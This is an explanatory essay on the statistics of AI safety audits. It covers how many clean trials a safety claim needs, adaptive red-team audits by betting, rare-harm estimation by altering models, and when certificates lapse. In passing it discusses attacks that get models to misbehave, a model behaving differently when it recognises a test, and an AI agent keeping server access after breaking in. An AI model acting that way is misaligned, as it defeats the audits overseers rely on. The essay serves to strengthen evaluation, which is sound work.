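It is safer to have people label a random sample of the responses under test. A method called prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate they find and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find failures in 1.2% of 1,000 responses, and the judge flags 3.1% of those responses but 2.8% of the full 10,000. The labelled sample was probably slightly worse than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate to about 1.1%. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method stayed reliable even with poor judges.

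How much human labeling an automated judge saves depends mostly on how often it flags acceptable responses. If a system fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 22%, however many responses it reads. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of acceptable responses, the reduction could reach about 70%.

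## How many tests a claim of safety needs

Even with a perfect judge and a well-described population, an auditor may not be able to run enough trials. Excluding a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many. A 1% limit is far too lax for some failures, such as giving usable help with a biological weapon.

### How often a bad model passes

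Kaur calculated how often a model with a given failure rate completes a test without failing. The table includes test sizes of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and 2,100, the size of the largest of eight public test sets Kaur examined.

| True failure rate | Passes 520 trials | Passes 2,100 trials | Passes 10,000 trials | Trials needed to keep this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost never | almost never | 299 |
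| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | almost never | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight test sets are large enough to support a limit of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. A run on AdvBench with no harmful outputs still supports an upper confidence bound of 0.57%, about 1 in 174. Kaur would rather developers publish that bound than say only that they observed no harmful outputs.

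Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the last one, and supporting that claim takes much more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

### What a clean result is worth as evidence

Kaur's measure of how far a result should shift belief between two failure rates has a simple formula for clean tests. If the rates are p and half of p, n clean trials favour the lower one by a factor of

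[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

With 520 trials and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the factor is about 14, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should end up 93% sure of the lower one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 1.3, and the same person should end up only 56% sure.

A test run that includes a failure can still be evidence for the lower of two failure rates. In 520 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate fails about five times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate fails two or three times, so exactly one failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, exactly one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, which is slightly stronger evidence than a run with no failures would give for the lower rate.

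How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. The regulator should then wait until the evidence favors safety by 100 to 1, which takes 915 clean trials when p is 1%, about 9,200 when it is 0.1% and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

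### A boundary that depends on the budget

For any testing budget, there is a failure rate below which a clean result means little. If the auditor can afford N independent trials and wants evidence of F to 1 for the halved rate, the boundary is roughly

p = 2 × ln(F) / N

Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 trials are feasible and asks only for evidence of 2 to 1, which puts the boundary at about 1 in 72,000. If the auditor wants 100 to 1, the boundary rises to about 1 in 11,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than the boundary, people should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence. No one knows which harms these are, because their true rates are largely unmeasured.

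The mathematics is sound, but the figure of 100,000 is an assumption, probably too low for single prompts. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small open models, or more than 3 million responses per model. Because the same 313 requests were repeated, these responses would count as far fewer independent trials in a certificate that covers many kinds of request. An auditor may therefore run out of varied, realistic requests and trustworthy verdicts before running out of computing power. But for attacks that each take an expert a whole day, even 1,000 trials would be a lot.

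### Attacks that tell models apart

A skilled attacker who searches for failures can learn much more from a single campaign than a tester who works through a fixed list of prompts.

Suppose a method of attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign using it fails, the evidence favours the model being acceptable by 9 to 1, because the attack fails nine times as often against acceptable models. If an unsafe model instead fails 0.1% of trials on a fixed list of prompts, and an acceptable one fails 0.05%, it takes about 4,400 trials without a failure to reach 9 to 1.

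Now suppose the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models. Five failed campaigns then favor the model being acceptable by less than 8 to 1. If the attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failures are no evidence that a model is acceptable, however high its success rate. This is why Kaur objects to judging a method by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it gets the model to misbehave. The auditor needs to know that rate for acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

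Kaur made up these success rates to illustrate the argument, and real ones would be hard to get. An auditor would have to try the attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish how well their attacks work on them. The auditor would also need a model known to be acceptable, but deciding whether a model is acceptable is the purpose of the audit.

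### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders usually can't do even the simplest of these calculations, because developers rarely publish exact counts. Kaur proposes a 22-field form that developers would fill in for each model and each kind of harm. The table groups the main fields.

| Topic | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Scope | The kind of harm, the attacker in mind, and whether testers used fixed prompts or adaptive attacks |
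| Counts | What counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of responses per prompt |
| Related prompts | The correlation between them and the effective sample size |
| Bounds | An exact upper confidence bound, and another that allows for the correlation |
| Strength of the method | How often it succeeds against unsafe and against acceptable models |
| Coverage | How far the prompts are from real use, and how well the results hold up under rewording and new attacks |
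| Conclusion | The strongest claim the test supports, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test |

Kaur writes that developers already have all this information when they evaluate a model. They surely have the counts, but it is doubtful that they have the correlation, which they can't learn from a clean run, or the success rate against acceptable models. Still, they could publish the counts now, and anyone could use them to work out a basic bound.

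### Claims that a capability is absent

Developers also use clean results to argue that a model can't do something dangerous at all. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat this claim as a hypothesis test. They presume that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold, such as once in 100 attempts, so "absent" means that it succeeds less often than that.

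The test showed that several widely cited published evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Stopping once the evidence is strong enough could reduce the number of trials needed.

They also give corrections for testing many capabilities at once. Whether an auditor needs one depends on what the certificate covers. Suppose the auditor tests for ten capabilities, each at the 5% error level, and issues a separate certificate for each. If the model has all ten at rates just above the threshold and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is about 40%. The simplest correction is to test each capability at the 0.5% level, which raises the number of clean trials needed from 299 to 528 for a threshold of 1%. An auditor who issues a single certificate, and only if the model passes all ten tests, needs no correction,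 for the same reason that election auditors need none when they check several statements about one contest.

A model may also fail a test because the tester didn't draw out its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute considers inability a good argument for safety when a system's capabilities are low enough and its developers explain why their tests would have found the ability if the system had it. The Institute becomes less confident as results approach the level at which a system would need stronger safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability.

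### A certificate with two numbers

A complete certificate must state both a limit on the failure rate and the chance of passing a model that exceeds it. *PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) does this for models under attack. It calls a model (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that has a chance of at most ζ of passing a model whose risk is above α. In acceptance sampling, α is the limiting quality and ζ is the consumer's risk.

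Their experiments use image classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to an image, and the classifier fails if it recognised the original but gets the altered version wrong. The researchers set α at 10% and ζ at 5% and tested 1,000 images. By their formula, a classifier passes if the attack succeeds on at most about 80 of them.

Attackers can also adjust the settings of an attack, so the classifier has to pass under the settings that are worst for it. Trying every combination would take too long, so Liu and colleagues use an algorithm to search for the worst one. Their proof requires a stricter pass mark to allow for the chance that the search misses it. In one experiment, ResNet-50, a common classifier, met the 5% threshold when the attacker could change an image by up to 0.16 on a standard measure, but not when the limit was 0.17.

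The certificate applies only to the named attack, the stated amount of change and pictures like the ones tested, so it does not cover attacks invented later. Readers still learn more from it than from most AI test results, because they know how much risk the certificate allows and how often the procedure wrongly grants it.

### From one attempt to many

When users or attackers can keep trying, even a low failure rate per attempt may not be low enough. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate has to be about 1 in 100,000, and showing this takes nearly 300,000 trials without a failure.

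Angell and colleagues found that repeating requests can reveal many more failures. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models they tested, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the 313 requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely words. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and the risk then also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test of two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The testers had split a task into four steps and started each model ten times at the beginning of each step, from a prepared state. Every attempt failed. How many attempts could such a model make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%?

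If the model's true success rate is 8.8% at every step, the chance of 40 failures in a row is 2.5%, so that result can't rule out an 8.8% rate at 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. Each try at a single step counts as one attempt. In B attempts, such a run can start in B − 3 places, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)/16,600. That stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises this limit to 185.

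If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes, consecutive or not. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same clean record supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. After 169 attempts, a model with this success rate would almost certainly have finished.

The number of trials an auditor needs depends on whether a failed step erases earlier progress, and the difference grows with the number of attempts. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task, an auditor needs about 1,200 clean trials if a failure erases all progress and about 16 million if it erases none. An AI agent that has broken into a server may well still have access after its next step fails, so auditors should assume that progress survives unless they have a good reason to think otherwise.

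Even the figure of 10 attempts depends on strong assumptions:

- The model has to go through the four steps in order, with no shortcuts or other routes to the goal.
- The testers fixed the number of trials in advance, and each trial at a step had the same chance of success whatever had happened before.
- In real use, the chance of success at each step is never higher than it was in the test, whatever the model has already tried or learned.

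The last assumption is the most likely to fail, and the test can't show whether it holds. The prepared starting states may be harder than the ones a model reaches on its own, and the model may learn from its mistakes. A hidden cause can also make attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose a weak password lets every step succeed in 8.8% of campaigns, and every step fails in the rest. Separate tests of each step would still show a success rate of 8.8%, but the chance of completing all four would also be 8.8%, instead of the 1 in 16,600 expected if the steps were independent.

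### The older argument about aircraft

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can demonstrate such a rate for complex software before it goes into use.

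One simple argument is that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for that long again before its first failure. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it takes to see a single failure in a system that fails about once in 10 billion hours. The average is over a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

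Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't remove the need for long testing. Testers find the most frequent faults early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. Developers who retrain a model after each successful attack should expect something similar, because the remaining failures are the ones testers rarely encounter.

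AI testers have a big advantage in that a developer can run a language model many thousands of times in parallel, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that few projects could afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but reply that the doubt then shifts to whether the test setup and the method for recognising failures are completely trustworthy. This is a serious worry for AI models, because a judge that wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms in a billion trials. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

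### Testing the parts

One reply is to test the parts of a system and calculate the reliability of the whole. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. That rate is calculated by multiplication, so no one has to run enough tests to measure it directly.

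But the failures usually aren't independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Testers also can't establish independence when failure rates are very low. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

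In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) derive a bound from tests of a system's components. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explain that it does not assume the components fail independently. The bound is much weaker than one that does. Suppose a chatbot does harm only if the model writes a dangerous answer and a separate filter lets it through, and each part has passed 3,000 trials without a failure. If the two fail independently, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is about 1 in 4 million. Without that assumption it is about 1 in 2,000, no better than the bound from 6,000 clean trials of the whole system. An auditor shouldn't take independence for granted, because a disguised request that fools the model could easily fool the filter too.

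### Making rare failures common

Auditors can also estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for the original model to fail. In importance sampling, they sample from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then weight each failure by how much less likely the original is to produce it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimated rate for the original is 1 in 10,000.

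Angell and colleagues create the altered version by changing the model's internal activity while it writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. With 500 samples they can estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's weights instead and estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included.

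Kaur acknowledges that a method which needs far fewer trials for rare harms would extend what testing can certify. These methods appear to need far fewer trials, but they require access to the inside of the model, which most outside evaluators don't have. If the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, most samples will miss that failure and the estimate will usually be too low, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the results. The estimates can also be rough. On a small model, with 128 samples per estimate, the method that reached one in a billion was typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of runs. That may be accurate enough to decide where to look next, but a certificate needs an upper bound with a known chance of error.

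Each estimate also applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor still has to sample widely from users' requests. They also found that estimates for a set of requests can help predict the risk for new ones. The work is moving quickly, but *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as being at an early stage. Its method needs no altered model and instead spends more of the sampling budget on promising half-finished responses.

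### Starting from what is already known

Auditors are seldom completely ignorant about a system before they test it. They may know how it was built and how similar systems have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed for self-driving cars among other systems, uses this knowledge without requiring a full prior. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the assessor may need to state only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits that belief.

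For example, an auditor might want to be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the auditor is already 90% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, about 830 trials without a failure are enough, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. An auditor who is only 50% sure needs about 3,270, so the weaker belief doesn't reduce the testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that the other evidence has to justify very strong beliefs, and that the method doesn't solve all the problems of ultra-high reliability.

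A belief of 90% could come from a developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n projects so far. If we start out knowing nothing about how often the method works, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with ten successful models would get 11/12, or about 92%. But someone would first have to show that all ten met the stricter limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes either about 30,000 trials without a failure for each model or a long record of safe use. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones closely, but developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old ones couldn't.

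A developer can build up such a record in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars in which the developer limits early deployment to contain the risk, and failure-free driving gradually supports stronger predictions. However, the first passengers and everyone else on the road bear a risk that testing couldn't rule out.

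## AI audits that stop when the evidence is strong enough

A rule that requires 299 clean trials fixes the amount of testing in advance. Auditors would often rather look at the results as they come in, so they can stop early when a system is clearly good or bad and run more trials when the answer is close. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra look adds to the chance of error.

Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 5%, for which the zero-failure rule needs 59 trials. If one trial fails, the auditor might extend the test to a total of 93 trials and allow one failure, which is also a sound plan at the 5% error level. After a second failure, the auditor might extend it to 124 trials and allow two, and so on.

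| Trials so far | Failures allowed | Chance that this plan alone passes a system failing 5% of the time | Chance that the system has passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

After four looks at the results, the chance of a false certification is more than twice the stated 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test forever will eventually reject a true presumption.

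Clinical trials deal with this by setting a stricter standard for each look at the data. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a public leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 percentage points cut the testing by 80%. That margin is small enough for many comparisons between models, but far too large for checking a 1% limit on failures. The method also requires the auditor to set the maximum number of looks beforehand.

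Election audits such as BRAVO have no such restriction, because their error limit holds at every point in the audit. Researchers, including some who worked on election audits, have applied the same mathematics to AI. Aaditya Ramdas, who co-wrote *RiLACS*, also helped develop the first fairness audits of this kind.

### Betting against a system

Statisticians call the method testing by betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each trial against a presumption, here that the system fails at least 5% of the time. If the presumption is true, the stake must not grow on average, like the running score in BRAVO, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5% (in general, the chance of ever reaching 1/*a* is at most *a*). If the stake reaches 20, the auditor rejects the presumption and passes the system.

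A simple bet compares the 5% limit with the failure rate the auditor hopes for, say 1%. Each clean trial multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the system fails exactly 5% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

With a higher failure rate, the average is below 1. After 73 clean trials the stake passes 20 and the audit can stop. If one trial fails along the way, the auditor needs 39 more clean trials to make up for it, for a total of 113. Fixed plans would need fewer trials, 59 if they allowed no failures and 93 if they allowed one, but the auditor would have to choose between them before starting.

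The auditor could also bet that the system never fails. Each clean trial would then multiply the stake by 1/0.95, so 59 clean trials would be enough to pass the system, but a single failure would wipe out the stake. This is the most aggressive bet possible, and it is equivalent to the zero-failure rule. No other bet can pass a system with fewer clean trials, so a 1% limit still requires at least 299.

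Some anytime-valid methods are much less efficient. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that stops as soon as a model's rate of violations on a given prompt is clearly below or clearly above a limit. Its formula is simple and holds at every point in the test, but with a 5% limit and a 5% error level, a model needs about 1,220 trials without a violation to pass.

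### Fairness audits by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) introduced these audits for testing whether a system treats two groups alike. The auditor looks at one decision from each group at a time. With a bet of 0.2 that a lender favours men, the stake grows by a fifth when the lender approves the man and refuses the woman, shrinks by a fifth when it does the opposite, and otherwise stays the same. If approval rates are equal, gains and losses balance on average. The auditor can change the size and direction of the bet after every pair, but must set each bet before seeing the next result. As with margins in ballot polling, halving the gap between the groups' approval rates roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

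Chugg and colleagues used credit and census data to compare betting with repeated ordinary tests. Repeating the ordinary test after each new batch without correction flagged fair models as unfair far more often than the stated error level. An auditor can fix this by halving the error level with each new batch, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, but the corrected test was usually slower than betting.

These audits start from the presumption that the system is fair. The error level limits the chance of falsely accusing a fair system, which is a producer's risk, and failing to reject a system doesn't show that it is fair. Chugg and colleagues also define fairness as exactly equal averages. Few real systems will meet that standard, and a long enough audit should catch even a trivial gap. To certify a system as fair, an auditor would need to start from the presumption that it is unfair and allow some gap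 between the averages.

A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), comes closer to this. It models its method on election audits and describes it as risk-limiting. Its audits stop early when a system is fair under the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The data came from audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and is described in *Auditing Work* (2024) as the first law of its kind.

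The thesis reports that its audits found violations 100% of the time. The datasets are finite, so an auditor who keeps sampling eventually has all the data, which makes this result less surprising. When comparing several groups, the audits confirmed fairness after sampling 66% of the data on average. That saves about a third of the work, much less than an election audit saves in a large contest with a wide margin.

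### An auditor who hunts for weak spots

A random sample of all uses reveals little about a small group of users whom the system serves badly. Many developers therefore test 10 to 50 cases they pick as they go, following up wherever the system seems weak. Such a sample can't show how often the system fails overall, so Zhou and colleagues asked what else developers can learn from it.

They define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a stated share of all uses, such as 5%, and on which the system's accuracy is below a stated threshold, such as 85%. The auditor then tests two opposing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's search will reach a failure mode within a set budget of cases and stay on failure modes from then on. The system has a failure mode if the auditor rejects the model's hypothesis,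 and it passes this particular audit if the auditor's hypothesis is rejected instead.

For the first test, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will get it wrong. If the accuracy threshold is 85% and the auditor suspects the accuracy is 65%, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76. When the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 1.

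If no failure mode exists, the system is at least 85% accurate in every group the auditor is allowed to pick, so no choice of group makes the bet favourable. The auditor can therefore use everything learned so far to pick the next group and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if the system is only 60% accurate on, say, chemistry questions, an auditor who keeps betting on chemistry will reach 20 after about 17 questions on average.

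The guarantee depends on drawing cases at random within the group. An auditor who writes the hardest chemistry question they can think of hasn't drawn one at random from the questions users ask. In most red-teaming, auditors write their own cases like this. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result then applies to cases written that way, and that the weak spot may be rarer in real use than the stated 5%.

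#### What a pass means

A pass takes longer because the auditor might still find a failure mode until the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance. Once the budget runs out, the auditor starts a second stake, which grows when the system gets the chosen cases right. With a budget of 40 cases, a threshold of 85% and a bet on 95% accuracy, the earliest possible pass comes after 66 cases. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing.

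Such a pass can mean very little. If a model is bad at chemistry and the auditor asks only about physics, the model will probably pass. The calculation will still be correct, because this auditor's search didn't lead to a failure mode. The 5% limits only the chance of being wrong about the search, so the chance of false certification can be higher.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites if the auditor's method is sure to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists, and if the budget grows without limit. A pass would then mean that the system has no failure modes. Real audits have finite budgets, so a certificate of this kind would also need evidence of how good the auditor is at finding weak spots. Testing the auditor on models with planted weaknesses, much as the researchers did in their experiments, could provide that evidence.

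#### The experiments

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions. Zhou and colleagues assigned each kind of question a probability of being answered correctly, instead of running a real model. In the versions with a weak spot, this probability was between 25% and 77% for chemistry and at least 85% for biology and physics. The main automated auditor trained small neural networks on the results so far to predict where the simulated model would do badly, and could check up to 250 questions.

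This auditor found the weak spot much more often than auditors following a plan fixed in advance. The fixed plans often passed the model even though it was bad at chemistry. When there was no weak spot, every method passed the model at a high rate, but the better auditors needed more questions because they searched harder.

An auditor who knew where the weak spot was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. These quick decisions were all findings of failure, because the auditor could not give a pass before using all 40 questions in the budget.

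The second experiment tested a real system that reads hospital notes and records patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 kinds of information. Eleven of them fell below the threshold, which was set at 83%. The auditor wasn't told which, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the methods ranked much as they had in the first experiment. A third test, with simulated errors in recognising bird species, gave similar results.

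### Choosing what to check next

Choosing questions adaptively can also save work when the goal is an overall rate. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts test questions into groups with similar results and takes the next question from the group that adds most to the uncertainty. Suppose a model gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Its results vary when the two kinds are mixed but not within each group, so a few questions from each should be enough to estimate the score. On three well-known benchmarks, the method needed 20% to 40% fewer questions to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95% confidence. If the questions run out before the result is precise enough, the method alerts the user that more are needed.

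Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative about a new one. Their error limit holds even if the predictions are bad, but picking questions uniformly at random was sometimes faster. If the selection rule makes some questions very unlikely to be picked, the auditor has to give their answers a huge weight when they are, and must keep all bets small to avoid losing the whole stake on one answer.

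Financial auditors face the same choice when they check a company's transactions. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends election audits to financial ones. Votes all count the same, but an error in a $50,000 invoice can matter a thousand times as much as one in a $50 invoice. Under the paper's method, auditors are therefore more likely to pick larger invoices, with probabilities proportional to their value, and they correct for this when they estimate what share of the money the company has misstated.

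An AI system can help by predicting how wrong each invoice is. If auditors know that the predictions are accurate to within a certain margin, they can draw the suspicious invoices more often. Otherwise they draw invoices by value alone and use the predictions only to correct for luck in the draw. The correction shrinks if the predictions don't match what the auditors find. In simulations, good predictions reduced the number of invoices to check. The saving was smaller when predictions were bad, but the stated confidence still held.

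An AI auditor could use an automated judge in the same way, to choose which of last month's logged conversations people should read. The auditor would then not have to trust the judge's verdicts. But those logs, like the company's invoices, are records of the past, and a certificate is usually about future conversations.

### When the evidence never becomes strong enough

Financial auditors can reach certainty by checking every invoice. If they have found misstatements worth 1% of the total, and the unchecked invoices are worth another 3%, the true figure must be between 1% and 4%. That range narrows to a single figure as they check the rest. An election audit that doesn't stop early becomes a full hand count, which establishes who won according to the paper ballots. An AI audit has no last trial, so it ends undecided if the stake hasn't reached 20 when the audit's budget runs out.

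This happens most often to systems close to the limit. The table shows roughly how many trials a system needs on average to pass under a 5% limit, if the auditor makes the best possible bet for the system's true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Average number of trials to pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 1% | 120 |
| 2% | 250 |
| 3% | 610 |
| 4% | 2,700 |
| 4.5% | 11,000 |

Auditors don't know the true failure rate, so they will usually need more tests than the table shows. If they bet on 1%, as in the earlier example, the stake tends to shrink whenever the true rate is above 2.5%, and a system that fails 3% of the time will probably never pass. They can avoid this by adjusting the bet to the results so far, but that can't lower the figures in the table.

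Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show how common undecided audits can be. They audited models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using at most 4,000 queries and allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. All the models in the table below exceeded that gap. The first two rows compare all men with all women, and the last two compare only those who actually earn more than $50,000.

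| True gap (percentage points) | Average queries | Runs that found the violation | Runs that ended undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| 8.2 | 2,492 | 30% | 70% |
| 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

Each row is based on only 20 runs, and the stopping points don't exactly guarantee error rates because they come from a simpler test. For another model, which was within the tolerance, 10% of runs wrongly found a violation. But none of the runs in the table wrongly cleared a model.

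In the last two rows, the undecided runs had used up the whole pool of 3,362 people. By then the auditor could calculate the gap in the pool exactly, and doing so gave the right answer every time. The sequential test was still inconclusive because its formula treats those people as a sample from a larger population. An election auditor who has read every ballot is finished, since there are no other voters to draw conclusions about.

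Chugg and colleagues describe a way for an audit that has run out of money to sometimes still reach a decision. The auditor draws a single random number between 0 and 1 and rejects the presumption if the stake is at least 20 times that number. With a stake of 8, the chance of rejection is 40%, and the overall error level is still 5%. The mathematics is correct, but it would be hard to explain to a hospital that its chatbot's certificate depended on a random draw.

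It is better to settle in advance what an undecided audit means. If it means no certificate, the chance of false certification stays below 5%, but developers whose systems are good but close to the limit may go uncertified. An election audit never leaves a rightful winner unconfirmed in this way. Those developers can pay for more trials later, and if the system hasn't changed, the auditor can continue from a stake of 8 instead of starting again at 1. The auditor shouldn't let them start again after a bad run, for the same reason that a buyer shouldn't let a supplier resubmit a rejected lot unchanged.

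## What can undo the guarantee: changed systems, recognised tests and no full count

An AI system can change after the audit, it can behave differently during a test, and nobody can check every use of it. Any of these can make a correctly calculated certificate misleading. By contrast, a bolt stays the same after an inspector measures it, a ballot doesn't react to being read, and people can check all the rest if a sample of either gives a bad or unclear result.

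### Which changes should end a certificate

A hospital's chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It also has filters that check inputs and outputs, and the developer may connect it to tools such as a patient database. A change to any of these parts can change how often the chatbot fails, so a certificate should list the exact version of each one, along with settings such as the temperature. The auditor can also record a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator can then check whether the system in use is still the certified one.

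If every change ended the certificate, developers would have a reason to put off even useful repairs. Some changes don't need a full new audit. If a new version handles at most 0.2% of uses differently, its failure rate can rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, because only those uses can turn into new failures. By the rule of three, showing that the versions differ this rarely takes about 1,500 comparisons without a difference. This is easy for a new filter, since a program can count how often the old and new filters disagree. But a new model's wording differs in nearly every answer, so the auditor has to start again.

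These new audits could follow a schedule based on the switching rules that factories use, treating each version of the system as a lot. Suppose a developer releases twelve versions in a year, all slightly above a 1% limit. If the auditor requires 299 clean trials for each version, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. If the auditor instead requires 459 clean trials after the first rejection, which lowers the error level to 1%, that chance falls to about 15%. A developer could return to the normal test after several passes in a row.

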